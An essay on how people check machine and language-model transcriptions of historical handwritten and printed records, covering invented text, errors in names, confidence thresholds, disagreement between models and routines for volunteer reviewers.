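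Abbreviations cause a similar problem in older records. The clerks who wrote the medieval court rolls left letters out of about half the words, and a full transcription has to supply them. In the workflow Isom (2025) describes in *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis*, a recogniser reads the line with its abbreviations, a language model corrects that reading against the image, and the model then writes the words out in full. In one example, the corrected reading has "p'ducit" ("he produces"), but the full version has "producunt" ("they produce"). Two men were bringing the case, so the plural makes better sense and may be what the clerk intended. But a reviewer who sees only the finished text can't tell that the ending came from the model.

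Skipped text is hard to notice because a volunteer who compares each word of the draft with the image will never reach a line that the software left out. Gardella and colleagues found that models omitted passages at the beginning, middle and end of pages. People skip lines too, usually when two lines begin or end with the same word and their eye jumps from one to the other. Brumfield suspects that this is more common in census sheets and account books than in letters. If so, reviewers are also more likely to lose their place in those records and overlook a line the machine missed.

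Invented text ranges from absurd to convincing. When FromThePage accidentally asked ChatGPT to correct blank pages, it always produced a letter from a researcher who claimed to have found coded writings from the American Revolution. Bastida also reports that Transkribus produced short phrases in French or German where ink had bled through the paper. Reviewers would notice these phrases in an English diary, but perhaps not in a diplomat's papers.

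In the Uruguayan test, Gardella and colleagues told the models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" where they couldn't read something. Most models still produced plausible words for an area with no recoverable writing. The words differed from model to model, which suggests that they came from the models' training and not from the page. Models also added people to lists of names that were fully legible. An extra name doesn't break the grammar of a list, so a reviewer would have to count the entries or match them one by one to notice it.

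A model's notes can make an invented detail more convincing. Cohen also called Gemini 3 Pro's transcription of a second letter perfect, but *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job* points out that the model had marked the word "transmitted" as crossed out when nobody had crossed it out. The model had added a note suggesting that the writer meant to replace the word, to avoid repeating himself, and forgot to.

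### Names, dates and amounts

A reader can often guess from the rest of the sentence that "Votes" is wrong, but a wrong surname is harder to spot because almost any surname would fit. Many people also search archives for names and numbers, so errors in these matter more to them than a missing comma. A genealogist, for example, may not find an ancestor whose surname was transcribed incorrectly.

Some of the worst published results come from a guest register that visitors to the Hermitage plantation, near Savannah, signed between 1933 and 1935. Two historians used a customised version of GPT-4o to transcribe it. According to *Gemini as Transcriber?*, the model misread 12% of the dates, 27% of the names and 36% of the places. *Reading for Structure*, an account by one of the historians, adds that without detailed instructions the model added visitors who were not in the register and merged separate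 entries. Hundreds of people wrote in the book, so neither the software nor a reviewer could adapt to the handwriting.

Newer programs vary widely in accuracy. UVA Library's *Gamechanger* describes a 2026 trial by University of Virginia librarians using the handwritten daybooks of the Richmond police guard. Microsoft's Copilot got every name it transcribed wrong, while Gemini was the most accurate program tested. In Humphries's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* (2025), names and numbers account for only 6% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors. If that share applies to all the words it got wrong by the strictest count, about 27 in every 10,000 words would be incorrect names or numbers. But names and numbers are a small part of most texts, so each one could be much more likely to be wrong than the average word.

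Humphries explains that these errors persist because a model can't predict whether a writer meant 1765 or 1766 unless the page is part of a sequence, such as a journal. Without that sequence, the model and the reviewer both have to rely on the strokes alone.

Isom's court records show how correcting a draft can hide a wrong name. In one fifteenth-century case, the recogniser spelled the surname of Nicholas and John Brome five ways: Grome, Byune, Gromne, Breme and Grone. A reviewer would have seen at once that something was wrong, and two of the spellings began with the right letter. The language model then corrected the text against the image and changed the name to "Grome" throughout, which made it consistent but still wrong. A later step that looked specifically for misread names changed it to "Brome".

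That last step failed in another case, where the recogniser misread the name Calney and the model's alternatives didn't include the right reading. The same transcription changed the subject of the lawsuit from the detention of a bullock ("unius boviculi") to the detention of goods ("bonorum"). A reviewer could miss this change because a lawsuit over goods is plausible and the transcription had about 6.3% of its words wrong, which is a good score for this handwriting.

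Gardella and colleagues found that models replaced one person or country with another, usually where the original was clearly legible. This is worrying because reviewers tend to check smudged text more closely than clear text. The pages were mostly typed and the models were ones people can run on their own computers, so stronger commercial models may make these errors less often with handwriting.

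Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lighthouse* a chatbot they were building to answer questions about the papers of John Henry McCray, a Black newspaper editor in South Carolina. In pilot tests on handwritten documents, language models produced text that was fluent and broadly accurate but less reliable on the names of people, organisations and places. The team therefore kept its older, rougher transcripts from 2018 and cleaned them up, reasoning that it was better to lose information than to fabricate it.

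That choice makes sense for a chatbot, which will repeat a wrong name to people who never see the document. But Aydin and colleagues don't say how many names each method got wrong, and the old software was so bad at handwriting that they had to discard some transcripts. A project with volunteers can use the better draft and have them check the names, as long as they know to check even names that look right.

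### Ten errors that may be worse than 24

Zhang and colleagues also looked at what kinds of errors remained after Gemini had corrected a transcription. They chose a hard case: 161 words from a court roll about fifty years older than anything in their recogniser's training data, with smudges, unclear handwriting and unusual abbreviations. The recogniser made 24 errors. After Gemini's corrections there were ten, so the share of correct words rose from 85% to 94%.

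The team's three medievalists sorted the errors into three grades, from least to most serious:

1. A misspelt word that the reader can easily understand. The reader corrects it and moves on.
2. A word that makes no sense. The reader can't correct it from the text, but knows to go back to the manuscript.
3. A wrong word that fits the meaning of the passage. The reader has no reason to suspect it.

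In the first four lines, the recogniser made ten errors, nine in the first two grades and one in the third. Gemini's version had only four errors, but three were in the third grade.

Many of Gemini's changes were right. It corrected the recogniser's "peris" to "provisum" (provided) and "seatm" to "sectam" (suit). It changed the nonsense word "tonmunti" to "communi", one letter away from the correct "commune". But it also dropped "totius", so the counsel "of our whole realm" became the counsel "of our realm", and it changed "ea" to "eam" where the recogniser had been right and the handwriting was especially clear.

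Zhang and colleagues recommend never using Gemini's version without the recogniser's beside it. Whether the corrected version is worse for a reviewer depends on how much more often they miss a misleading error than an obvious one. Let a be the share of first- and second-grade errors they miss, and b the share of third-grade errors they miss. In these four lines, they would leave:

- 9a + b errors in the recogniser's version
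- a + 3b errors in Gemini's version

Gemini's version ends up with more errors than the recogniser's if a reviewer is more than four times as likely to miss a misleading error as an obvious one. For example, if a reviewer misses 10% of the obvious errors and 50% of the misleading ones, the recogniser's version is left with 1.4 errors on average and Gemini's with 1.6. Whatever the reviewer's miss rates, Gemini's version is also left with three times as many misleading errors on average, and these do the most harm.

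A volunteer reading a whole page for sense could easily miss three or four times as many misleading errors as obvious ones, because reading for sense finds only the obvious ones. Beck and colleagues found a much smaller gap in the experiment with printed tables described earlier, where people missed 18% of misspelt or invented numbers and 23% of real numbers from the wrong place. But those people had only to compare a single figure with a table and decide whether it was right.

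This evidence comes from four lines of one difficult case, and from the medievalists' judgment of what would mislead a reader. They didn't give either version to other reviewers and count the errors those reviewers missed. The grades also depend on the reader, because someone who knows no Latin would find "communi" as meaningless as "tonmunti" and would have to check both against the handwriting.

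FromThePage had a worse experience with text-only corrections in the 2024 test described earlier, which used an 1883 diary. Its founders told ChatGPT to act as a scholarly editor, and they called its corrections "absolutely poisonous". ChatGPT sensibly left personal names alone. Most of the result made sense, Bastida reports, but ChatGPT had no better reading of the handwriting than Transkribus and no more information about the diary's subject.

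Gemini's corrections to the court rolls lowered the error rate in 19 of the 20 test cases and raised it in one. The documents may explain the difference. Court clerks repeated the same legal formulas, so a model that knows the formula can often work out a missing word, while a diary is much less predictable. The models were also nearly two years apart, and FromThePage didn't publish a count of right and wrong corrections, so it isn't possible to tell how much the documents and the models each contributed.

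### Whether better models make review easier

Better models have sharply reduced the total number of errors. These are word error rates on the eighteenth- and nineteenth-century English documents that Humphries and his colleague Lianne Leddy use for testing, all for models from 2025:

| Model | All errors | Leaving out capitals and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.7% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 4% |
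| OpenAI's model in November 2025 | 23.5% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.4% | 1.3% |

*Gemini as Transcriber?* uses "significant" as shorthand for the errors in the last column, but nobody judged whether each error changed the meaning. "Moose" for "Mooss" counts as significant, and so would "Votes" for "Vetos".

Most of the errors left in Gemini 3 Pro's drafts are harmless. Humphries classed only 20 of 10,040 words as genuinely misread, such as "in" for "on" or "these" for "those". He found no invented text, and in his 2026 analysis he judged that none of the errors changed a document's meaning. But the same model often invented text when it read the medieval court rolls, so a manager can rely on Humphries's results only for documents like the ones he tested.

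The remaining errors are also harder to spot than a person's. Humphries cites research on typists in which 68% of errors were mechanical, such as hitting an adjacent key. A spelling checker would usually catch those slips. Humphries writes that Gemini 3 Pro never misspells a word. In 61% of its errors, it replaced what was on the page with something more probable, including standard spelling, capitals and punctuation. A reviewer used to checking volunteers' typing for typos will find almost nothing to correct.

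Even so, a better draft should normally lead to a better final text. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaves about 400 errors of the kind in the last column per 10,000 words, and Gemini 3 Pro leaves about 133. If reviewers missed a quarter of the errors in the Gemini 2.5 Pro draft, 100 would remain. They would have to miss three quarters of the errors in the Gemini 3 Pro draft to leave as many. The miss rate might rise that far because the remaining errors are harder to spot and reviewers' attention lapses when errors are rare, but it would have to triple.

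This comparison includes measured error counts and types, but not measured miss rates. No published experiment seems to have given volunteers an older and a newer machine draft of the same handwriting and counted the errors they left in each. The kinds of errors that remain, and the experiments in other fields, make it reasonable to infer that reviewers miss a larger share of a better model's errors, but this has not been tested directly.

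Reviewers have to read more to find each error in the newer draft. A reviewer who checks every word meets an error about every 25 words in the older draft, where 4% of words are wrong, and about every 75 words in the newer one, where 1.33% are wrong. At the two seconds per word assumed earlier, that is 50 seconds and two and a half minutes of checking per error, respectively. Some volunteers will enjoy having so little to fix, but others will wonder whether they are needed.

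Reviewing a more accurate draft also carries more risk of making the text worse. Humphries used to improve transcriptions by having a second model correct them against the images. With the latest models this no longer works, because the second model introduces about as many errors as it fixes. The same can happen with volunteers. If a volunteer wrongly changes one correct word in a hundred, they add about 96 errors to 10,000 words of the older draft, and must fix 24% of the existing errors to offset them. In the newer draft they add about 99, and must fix 74%.

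## Choosing which words and pages people check

For a small collection, people can check everything. At the two seconds per word assumed earlier, comparing 10,000 words with the images takes about five and a half hours. With the best drafts of English records, a reviewer who missed nothing would find about 130 misread words. A project with millions of pages can't check every word, so it has to choose. Reviewers can check the readings that the software scores as doubtful, the words that two programs read differently, or a random sample of the text that the software didn't mark as doubtful.

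Most of the evidence comes from paid staff and researchers, not volunteers, checking machine readings of handwriting. The most detailed test of disagreement used printed directories.

### A confidence threshold for the Norwegian census

After Norway's 1950 census, officials wrote a three-digit code in coloured pencil for each person's occupation. In *Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model*, Pedersen, Holsbø and colleagues (2021) used software to read 2.3 million of these codes. They wanted 97% of the codes to be right, about the accuracy they expect of a human transcriber, while having people check fewer than 100,000 images.

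The software gives each digit a confidence score between 0 and 1. The project accepts a code if every digit in it scores above a chosen threshold. Otherwise, a person checks it. A higher threshold sends more of the errors to people, but also more codes that were already right.

The team tried different thresholds on images with known answers and chose 0.65. They expected this to send people 68,000 images, including about 38,000 (56%) that the machine had misread. Once people were checking more than about 4% of the images, each additional check removed fewer errors.

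Their test also shows how many errors the threshold misses. The software misread 131 of 3,000 randomly chosen images, or 4.4%, which would be about 101,000 codes in the whole census. If people correct 38,000 of those, about 63,000 errors remain, or 2.7% of all codes. The project could therefore meet its 97% target even though people never saw nearly two thirds of the errors.

Reaching 99% would mean correcting another 40,000 images. Even if 56% of the extra images were wrong, people would have to check 72,000 more, or 140,000 in all. The true number would be higher, because the extra images would have better scores and so would more often be right.

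The threshold flagged 82,177 images. Another 16,156 had codes that were nonsensical, missing from the official list or missing from the training examples. The total of 98,333 was just inside the limit. Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues (2023), in *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data*, report that seven reviewers checked 90,000 of these images and corrected 63%. In a random selection, reviewers would have found an error in about one image in 23. The threshold saved a lot of time, and it probably also kept the reviewers alert, since errors were common.

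A threshold is only reliable on pages like the ones used to choose it. The team's earlier model did well on a sample of every fiftieth page, but gave too many people common occupations when it read the whole census. Nobody could see a difference between the two sets of images, yet a program trained to tell them apart usually succeeded. The team suspects that the sample pages were more worn from use. They trained the final model on images drawn at random from the whole census.

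### Why rare occupations suffered

The eleven most common occupations account for 70% of the codes, and 329 others make up the rest. The software had thousands of examples of some codes to learn from, but one or none of others. In the images that people reviewed, it had misread every instance of certain rare codes. For example, it tended to read 324 as 224, 334 or 384.

Reviewers could correct readings with low confidence scores, but they never saw the rare codes that the software had confidently misread as common ones. Pedersen and colleagues say that this happened fairly often and call it "more or less impossible to solve", though comparing the results with other records of the same people might reveal some cases.

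The rarest occupation codes make up about 0.5% of the data, or roughly 11,600 entries. If the software got all these entries wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point, but a historian looking for people in those occupations would find nobody.

### What agreement between reviewers can show

Each screen showed reviewers up to 60 images that the software had read as the same code, with that code at the top. They typed a new code under any image they thought the software had misread and left the others alone. An image a reviewer overlooked therefore looked the same in the results as one they approved.

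To test quality, Pedersen and colleagues had two reviewers check each of 9,000 images. The reviewers agreed on 86.4% of the images and disagreed on 8.9%. For the rest, at least one reviewer had marked the code as uncertain. The team concluded that one reviewer per image is enough.

But both reviewers had seen the same machine reading, so they could have agreed because both missed the same error. Suppose the machine misreads 600 of 1,000 images, and each reviewer overlooks 60 of those errors but makes no other mistakes. If they overlook completely different errors, they disagree on 120 images and agree on 88%. If they overlook the same errors, they agree on 100%. Either way, each reviewer leaves 6% of the images wrong, so the higher agreement doesn't mean higher accuracy.

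Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of the two reviewers must be wrong. The average reviewer therefore got at least 4.5% of these images wrong, and more if both were wrong on some of them. In 45% of the disagreements, one reviewer had kept the machine's code and the other had changed it, so either the first had missed an error or the second had made a false correction.

Most of the reviewers said they could easily see when the machine's code didn't match the image, though one worried that the code might be influencing her. The professional transcribers also discussed hard images with colleagues, which is sensible but makes their judgments less independent. Having two people review the same image, with only one seeing the machine's code, would better test whether the code influences them.

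### Setting a threshold

A reading with a confidence score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. In *Effective Balancing Error and User Effort in Interactive Handwriting Recognition*, Serrano, Civera and colleagues (2014) found that their software gave a perfect score to over 40% of the words in a Spanish manuscript of 1545. Treating the scores as probabilities led to a serious underestimate of the number of errors.

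They solved this by looking at words that people had already checked. They sorted those words into bands by score and counted how many in each band were wrong. Take a new batch of 10,000 words, with invented numbers:

| Confidence band | Words | Share wrong in earlier checks | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 2% | 120 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 15% | 450 |
| Low | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |

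The batch should have about 1,170 errors. A project that can tolerate 6% of words being wrong needs people to check only the low band, which leaves about 570 errors. In a simulation of the method on the Spanish manuscript, an error target of 9% was met after the user checked 51% of the words. The simulated user never missed an error, so real people would have to check more.

A project in Bangladesh uses a much stricter threshold. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes software that drafts records from handwritten land registers, where a single wrong digit can attach land to the wrong record. Staff look at every draft. If every field scores at least 0.99 and no automatic check has raised a warning, staff see the values in large type beside the scan and can confirm them all with one key. Otherwise, they go through the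 page field by field.

The score for a field is the lowest probability that the model gave to any piece of its text. When a correct page is compared with an incorrect one, the correct page scores higher about 95% of the time. Using only the first piece of each field is hardly better than chance, because the misread digit often comes later.

For 15 villages not in the model's training data, the threshold sent 53% of the index pages to the quick check. Only 19 of those 2,702 pages were wrong, and 97% of all the wrong pages went to full review. But in five of the villages, fewer than 99% of the quick-check pages were right. Munim and colleagues advise starting each new village with a stricter threshold and auditing the pages that pass.

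They also timed four operators, who worked about three times as fast when checking drafts as when typing. On index pages, the operators got every field right on 59 of 60 drafts they checked and 56 of 60 pages they typed. On full records, which include long descriptions of the owners, they got every field right on 37 of 60 with drafts and 14 of 60 when typing. This is good evidence that drafts can help people transcribe handwriting, but the full-record comparison probably overstates the benefit. The model's training data and the correct answers both came from the project's earlier transcriptions, so the drafts would tend to follow the same spelling habits as the answers.

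Operators doing the quick check may eventually stop looking for errors, a weakness that such a short trial can't reveal. Only about one in 142 of the pages they see is wrong, so an operator may press the confirm key all morning without seeing an error. Sorting by confidence puts plenty of errors in the full review but very few in the quick check, where attention is most likely to lapse. Munim and colleagues didn't measure whether attention lapses over time, but a second person also has to approve every record.

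### Where machines disagree

Comparing transcriptions from two programs is a way to find doubtful words without relying on confidence scores, which general-purpose models don't always provide. If the programs read a word differently, at least one of them is wrong.

In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, Humphries tested this on the English records described earlier by comparing Gemini 3 Pro's draft with transcriptions by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. At least one of these two differed from the draft in 374 places, covering about 4% of the text. Checking those places against the images revealed 106 of the draft's 139 errors, not counting capitals and punctuation. Correcting those 106 errors would reduce the word error rate from about 1.4% to 0.33%.

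The draft was right in the other 268 places. A reviewer who wrongly changed 5% of those would add about 13 errors, far fewer than the 106 removed.

Some disagreements are only differences of style. FromThePage's *How Do You Know Whether AI Is "Good Enough"?* (2025) gives the example of how many dashes represent crossed-out text. Software can ignore such differences if the project decides in advance which ones don't matter.

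It also helps to flag words or fields rather than whole pages. Sara Brumfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Help With Boring Forms?*, describes running two models on three sample cards of engineering drawings, with the idea that volunteers would settle the differences. Both models did well, but they differed on every card, so flagging whole pages would have flagged them all. Humphries found about seven differences per page, so the same would happen with his records. Brumfield suggests collecting fewer fields by leaving out any that the project doesn't need and the models often disagree on, such as the drawing's scale.

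She also noticed that one model sometimes gave different answers when it read the same image again, mostly in hard fields such as names. Looking for such differences could help with languages that only one model reads well. A commenter on Humphries's post says that no other model matches Gemini on Polish handwriting. Comparing Gemini with a much weaker model would mostly flag the weaker model's mistakes.

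### The Double Triangle study

Yi uses disagreement twice to transcribe French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906:

1. Two models each read every field, such as a doctor's name or address. If their readings match, the software accepts them.
2. If they differ, a person looks at the image and both readings and decides.
3. Another pair of models and another person do the same separately.
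4. The software compares the two results, and a final reviewer settles any differences.

The detailed test covered one page, which listed 76 doctors in about 380 fields. Two people had transcribed it without seeing any machine text, and their reconciled version was the gold standard.

| Stage | Fields sent to a person | Word error rate before | Word error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Qwen | 70 (18.4%) | 8.7% and 4.4% | 3.0% |
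| Llama and Grok | 100 (26.3%) | 6.9% and 14.1% | 0.8% |
| Final review | 16 (4.2%) | 3.0% and 0.8% | 0.3% |

That is a large improvement, but two people made a total of 186 decisions, about one for every two fields, so the saving in labour is smaller than it appears from any one percentage.

Yi argues that very few errors should survive. If two models get shares ε₁ and ε₂ of the fields wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong about the same field is ε₁ × ε₂. The chance that both give the same wrong reading can't be higher than that:

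P(matching error) ≤ ε₁ × ε₂

For Claude and Qwen this gives 0.087 × 0.044 ≈ 0.0038, and for Llama and Grok 0.069 × 0.141 ≈ 0.0097. An error has to get through both pairs, so Yi multiplies the results:

0.0038 × 0.0097 ≈ 0.000037

Across 380 fields, that predicts about 0.014 errors, or one error in every 70 pages like this one, but two errors remained on the single page tested.

The calculation uses word error rates in place of field error rates. This can't explain the gap, even though a field with several words is more likely to contain an error. For the calculation to predict two errors, each of the four models would have to get about 27% of the fields wrong (380 × 0.27⁴ ≈ 2).

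One of the errors was in the name Douvillé, whose accent had printed as a faint dot. Llama and Grok both read "Douville", so the software accepted it. Qwen also left out the accent, but Claude skipped the doctor. The disagreement between Qwen and Claude went to a person, who accidentally left the entry blank. The final reviewer had to choose between "Douville" and a blank entry, and accepted "Douville" without noticing the dot.

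The other was "Taibout", which the page splits with a hyphen after "Tai". Claude, Qwen and Llama read "Taitbout". Grok read "Taihout", so a person had to choose between two wrong readings and picked "Taitbout". Both halves of the system then agreed, so the final reviewer never saw the word. Yi attributes the error to the hyphen, which looks like a faded letter. But the word is in the address, and Paris has a rue Taitbout, so the models may also have reproduced a spelling from their training data.

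Multiplying the error rates is valid only if one model's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. But a faint accent makes a mistake more likely for every reader, and models trained on similar text tend to guess the same familiar word. The formula also assumes that people correctly settle every disagreement they see. In this test, one person overlooked an entry, another chose a wrong reading, and the final reviewer had also judged the Llama and Grok readings.

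Humphries's results allow the same test on handwriting. Any word that either of the other two models misread would be among the 374 differences or the 33 errors that all three models shared, so neither model can have misread more than about 4% of the words. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on at most 0.16% of words (0.04 × 0.04), and the expected number of the draft's 139 errors shared by all three models would be about 0.2. They shared 33, about a third of which concerned page numbers or damaged words. Even without those, the number of shared errors is about 100 times the prediction.

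Shared errors are common in other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 97% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models should share fewer errors on handwriting, because a word can be misread in more ways than a question has wrong answers, but few of those misreadings will make sense in the sentence.

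Adding another general model may therefore help less than adding a different kind of system. Yi suggests pairing a general model with conventional text recognition, but in pilot tests the conventional output was too noisy to compare.

### Checking what the software accepted

A threshold misses errors that the software made confidently, and a comparison misses errors that every model shared, so somebody has to check a random share of the accepted readings. Yi applied the method to 13,595 fields and found no errors in a random check of 60 accepted readings, but a sample this small could easily miss an error rate of 3% or 4%. Yi had also discarded 150 of the 210 columns of print, mainly because the models agreed poorly on them or the layout was complex, so the check doesn't show how common errors are in the hardest material.

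The Norwegian reviewers didn't check any high-confidence codes. Checking 1,000 of them at random would have found about 28 errors, compared with more than 600 in 1,000 low-confidence codes. Random checks are a slow way to correct a text, but they are useful for finding what the other methods miss. To learn about rare occupations, the team would have had to deliberately check more of them, since 1,000 random codes would include only about five from the rarest ones.

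These figures show how much of the error each method put in front of people:

| Material | What people check | Share of the material | Share of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian occupation codes | Any digit below 0.65 | 3% | About 37% |
| Bengali index pages | Any field below 0.99 | 47% | 97% |
| Humphries's English records | Words on which another model differs | 4% | 76% |
| Any | A random 5% | 5% | About 5% |

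The materials are too different for this to be a contest, but the table helps to show when checking everything is worthwhile. Let c be the share of errors among the flagged words, and m the share of those that the reviewer misses. The share left in the text is

(1 − c) + c × m

If 76% of errors are flagged (Humphries's figure) and the reviewer misses 5% of those, 28% of all errors remain. Checking every word would work better if the reviewer missed fewer than 28% of the errors. A careful editor of a short text can probably do that, but a tired volunteer on a long one may not.

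For a large collection, it is usually better to check only the flagged words because this takes much less time. At five seconds each, Humphries's 374 flagged words take about half an hour, while checking all 10,000 words takes five and a half hours. In that time, a reviewer could check the flagged words in a text of more than 100,000 words. They would remove nearly ten times as many errors, assuming they would miss a quarter of the errors when checking every word.

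### Hiding the doubtful words

Once a project knows which words are doubtful, it can mark them or remove them from the draft. Marking alone may not help much. In the speech experiment described earlier, putting doubtful words in red didn't make people's corrections more accurate.

FromThePage tried replacing doubtful parts of the machine transcription with a puzzled-face emoji, so that volunteers have to read those parts of the page themselves. Bastida explains that the website asks ChatGPT to correct the Transkribus text without seeing the image, then puts an emoji wherever the two versions differ. It uses ChatGPT's version only to find these places and never shows it to volunteers.

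This is a clever way to prevent anchoring, since the volunteer sees neither reading. But a language model without the image can find only words that look wrong in context. It would probably hide "oellaves" but miss an error that fits the context. ChatGPT also left personal names alone, so a misread surname would stay in the draft. The model might also hide an unusual spelling that Transkribus had read correctly. Volunteers could assume the remaining words are correct and miss errors in them, much as clinicians in the medical experiment described earlier overlooked more cases when doubtful predictions were hidden.

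The student testers weren't very happy with the emoji, though Bastida doesn't say why. An undated FromThePage product page, *Make Transcription Easier with AI that Works for You*, still advertises the placeholders, but FromThePage's August 2026 summary of its AI features doesn't include them. The placeholders would be less useful in a Gemini draft, which contains little nonsense for a second model to find.

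### Finding the odd one out

Short entries that recur thousands of times allow a quicker check. *CENSUS-HWR* (Joshi, Sorenson and colleagues, 2023) describes a program called Reverse Indexing, built for the US census. It shows up to 12 images that the software has read as the same word, with that word at the top, and the user marks any that look different. Someone then uses a second program to type the words in the marked images.

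People can spot a different shape among similar ones without deciphering each entry, so the task suits beginners. One version runs on prison tablets, and inmates can do the work in exchange for tablet time. Joshi and colleagues don't report how many misreadings people catch, and they expect their data to contain more errors than professional transcriptions would.

Grouping works best when most of the predictions in a group are right. The Norwegian screens also grouped images by predicted code, but they held only doubtful images, and almost two thirds of the predictions were wrong, so there was often no consistent group for an error to stand out from. Grouping might have been more useful for the 2.25 million codes that nobody checked. At 60 to a screen, they would fill about 37,500 screens, which would take some 630 hours to review at a minute each. Reviewers might then notice a rare code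 that the software had read as a common one, because the other 59 images on the screen would show the common code.

A misreading would be harder to spot if the two digits looked nearly identical, which is often why the software confused them. Cutting entries out of the page also removes their context. The Norwegian transcribers missed being able to go back to the full page, especially when the software had cut off part of a code.

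### Using a machine to check volunteers

People can also use a machine to choose what to check after volunteers have finished. FromThePage's *We Thought This Transcriber Was a Bot* (2026) describes an institution that asked whether the company was secretly testing AI on its collection, because one transcriber's work looked machine-made. Each letter was a plausible reading, but the sentences often made no sense. The account's activity suggested that the transcriber was a person, and she explained that she transcribed unfamiliar handwriting one character at a time.

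One volunteer was conscientious, but her pages needed a second look. FromThePage suggests finding pages that need review by comparing volunteers' text with a machine transcription and checking those that differ most. The Library of Virginia is uneasy about giving volunteers AI drafts but was interested in this use, which keeps the volunteer's reading independent of the machine's.

Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework*, tested a similar idea on existing transcriptions in several languages. They trained a recogniser on the human transcriptions and stopped early, because recognisers learn regular patterns before they memorise mistakes. They ranked the lines by how much the recogniser's reading differed from the human one, and people checked those with a character error rate above 25%.

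Of the 50 highest-ranked lines in each set, 90% had a problem in a test set of historical Arabic manuscripts, more than 80% in Pashto texts, and about 70% in West African manuscripts. The problems included wrong text and badly cut or rotated images. The rest of these 50 lines were transcribed correctly, but the recogniser couldn't read the handwriting.

This finds lines that are badly wrong, but it would miss a single misread name. "Grome" for "Brome" changes only 2% of a 50-character line, and the recogniser got between 7% and 11% of characters wrong, so such a small difference would be hard to tell apart from the recogniser's errors. With a more accurate machine, small differences are worth checking. If a volunteer gets 9% of words wrong and the machine 1.3%, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree and one of them is right, the volunteer is wrong about 88% of the time.

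Comparing a volunteer's transcription with the machine's only works if the volunteer transcribed from scratch. If they began with the machine's draft and missed an error, the two versions will match there and the software won't flag it. The machine's reading can also bias the person doing the second check, so a project might mark the doubtful line and ask for a fresh reading before showing the machine's version.

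## How a volunteer should check a page

Nobody seems to have tested a complete checking routine on volunteers who correct machine transcriptions of handwriting. The routine below draws on experiments from other fields, the findings on machine errors in earlier sections, and advice from project organizers and volunteers.

1. Read each line in the image before looking at the machine's version of it.
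2. Compare the two line by line, working from the image to the text.
3. Check names, numbers and dates letter by letter.
4. Reread the whole page for sense, and go back to the image wherever something seems wrong.
5. Return to the page after a break of days or weeks.
6. Mark doubtful words instead of guessing, at every stage.
7. Pass the page to a second reader.

### Looking at the image first

Fairly good evidence supports reading the image before the machine's draft, though it all comes from other tasks. Combining a person's own answer with a machine's gave more accurate results than showing people the machine's answer as advice. People correcting speech transcripts were less affected by the machine's errors when they had to retype every word. The same should apply to handwriting, because a volunteer who has already read "wet" in the image is likely to notice that the draft has "well".

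On FromThePage, a volunteer can transcribe a whole page and then open a tab that compares the result with Gemini's draft, as the site's *How to Use Gemini Drafts in Your Projects* explains. Where the two differ, the website shows the volunteer's words in green and the draft's in red. This method saves no typing, so it suits short or important documents. For other documents, a volunteer can cover the draft with a sheet of paper and uncover it one line at a time.

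Volunteers should try to read a line before looking at the draft, even if the line seems illegible, and remember which words they couldn't read. They should be slower to accept any reading the draft gives for those words.

Working from the image to the text is meant to catch lines missing from the draft, which a reviewer could overlook because there is no text to correct. Models do leave out lines, but nobody has tested whether this method helps reviewers notice the gaps. *The Material Culture of Wills* builds line-by-line checking into its website by underlining one line of the will in red and showing several lines on either side. According to the project's Zooniverse FAQ, this keeps people focused on that line.

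Practitioners advise checking names and numbers letter by letter. The wills project recommends this for any difficult word, and the US National Archives' guide for volunteers, *Get Started Transcribing*, suggests comparing similar letters elsewhere in the document, since a writer usually forms them the same way. The advice makes sense because the rest of the sentence seldom reveals a wrong surname or date. Volunteers can compare letters only if they see enough of the document. Zooniverse's 2026 *AI Ethics Framework* recommends that projects showing only a word or phrase of a machine transcription also link to the full image.

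Some volunteers keep notes on what they have deciphered. Graham (2019), who transcribes for the Smithsonian, keeps an alphabetical list of unusual spellings, abbreviations and surnames that are easy to get wrong. The list saves working out the same name twice, but a mistake in it will be repeated on every page where the name appears, so even a listed name is worth checking against the image.

### Rereading and returning

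The advice to reread for sense and come back later comes largely from one volunteer in Gothenburg. In November 2019 the Swedish National Archives and the University of Gothenburg started a project to transcribe 25,000 pages of police records, mostly reports of petty crime from 1868 to 1902. Five volunteers typed more than 400 double pages, about 165,000 words, to train a handwriting recogniser, which reached a character error rate of 2.7%. Another 18 people then joined them to correct its transcriptions of the remaining pages.

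Kasperowski, Johansson and Karsvall (2024), in *Temporalities and Values in an Epistemic Culture*, report interviews with seven of these 23 volunteers. One described seeing six to eight errors per page at first, while working word by word without following the story, and finding more when reading for meaning. The volunteer then left the text for about two weeks, checked it again letter by letter, and found at least one or two more errors on each page.

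Interviews can't measure accuracy, and nobody scored these pages against a gold standard, so we don't know how many errors were left after the last reading or how many of the changes were wrong. Suppose the last reading found an average of 1.5 errors per page. The account is consistent with the volunteer catching three quarters of the errors still there, which would leave 0.5 per page, or only a quarter, which would leave 4.5.

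A rough estimate of the machine's errors suggests that one reading isn't enough. The double pages used for training had about 400 words, or 200 per page. In Boole's letter, 5% of the characters and 12% of the words were wrong. If the ratio of word errors to character errors was the same in Gothenburg, a character error rate of 2.7% would mean about 13 wrong words per page, roughly twice as many as the volunteer noticed at first. The handwriting varied a lot, though, and the volunteer was speaking from memory.

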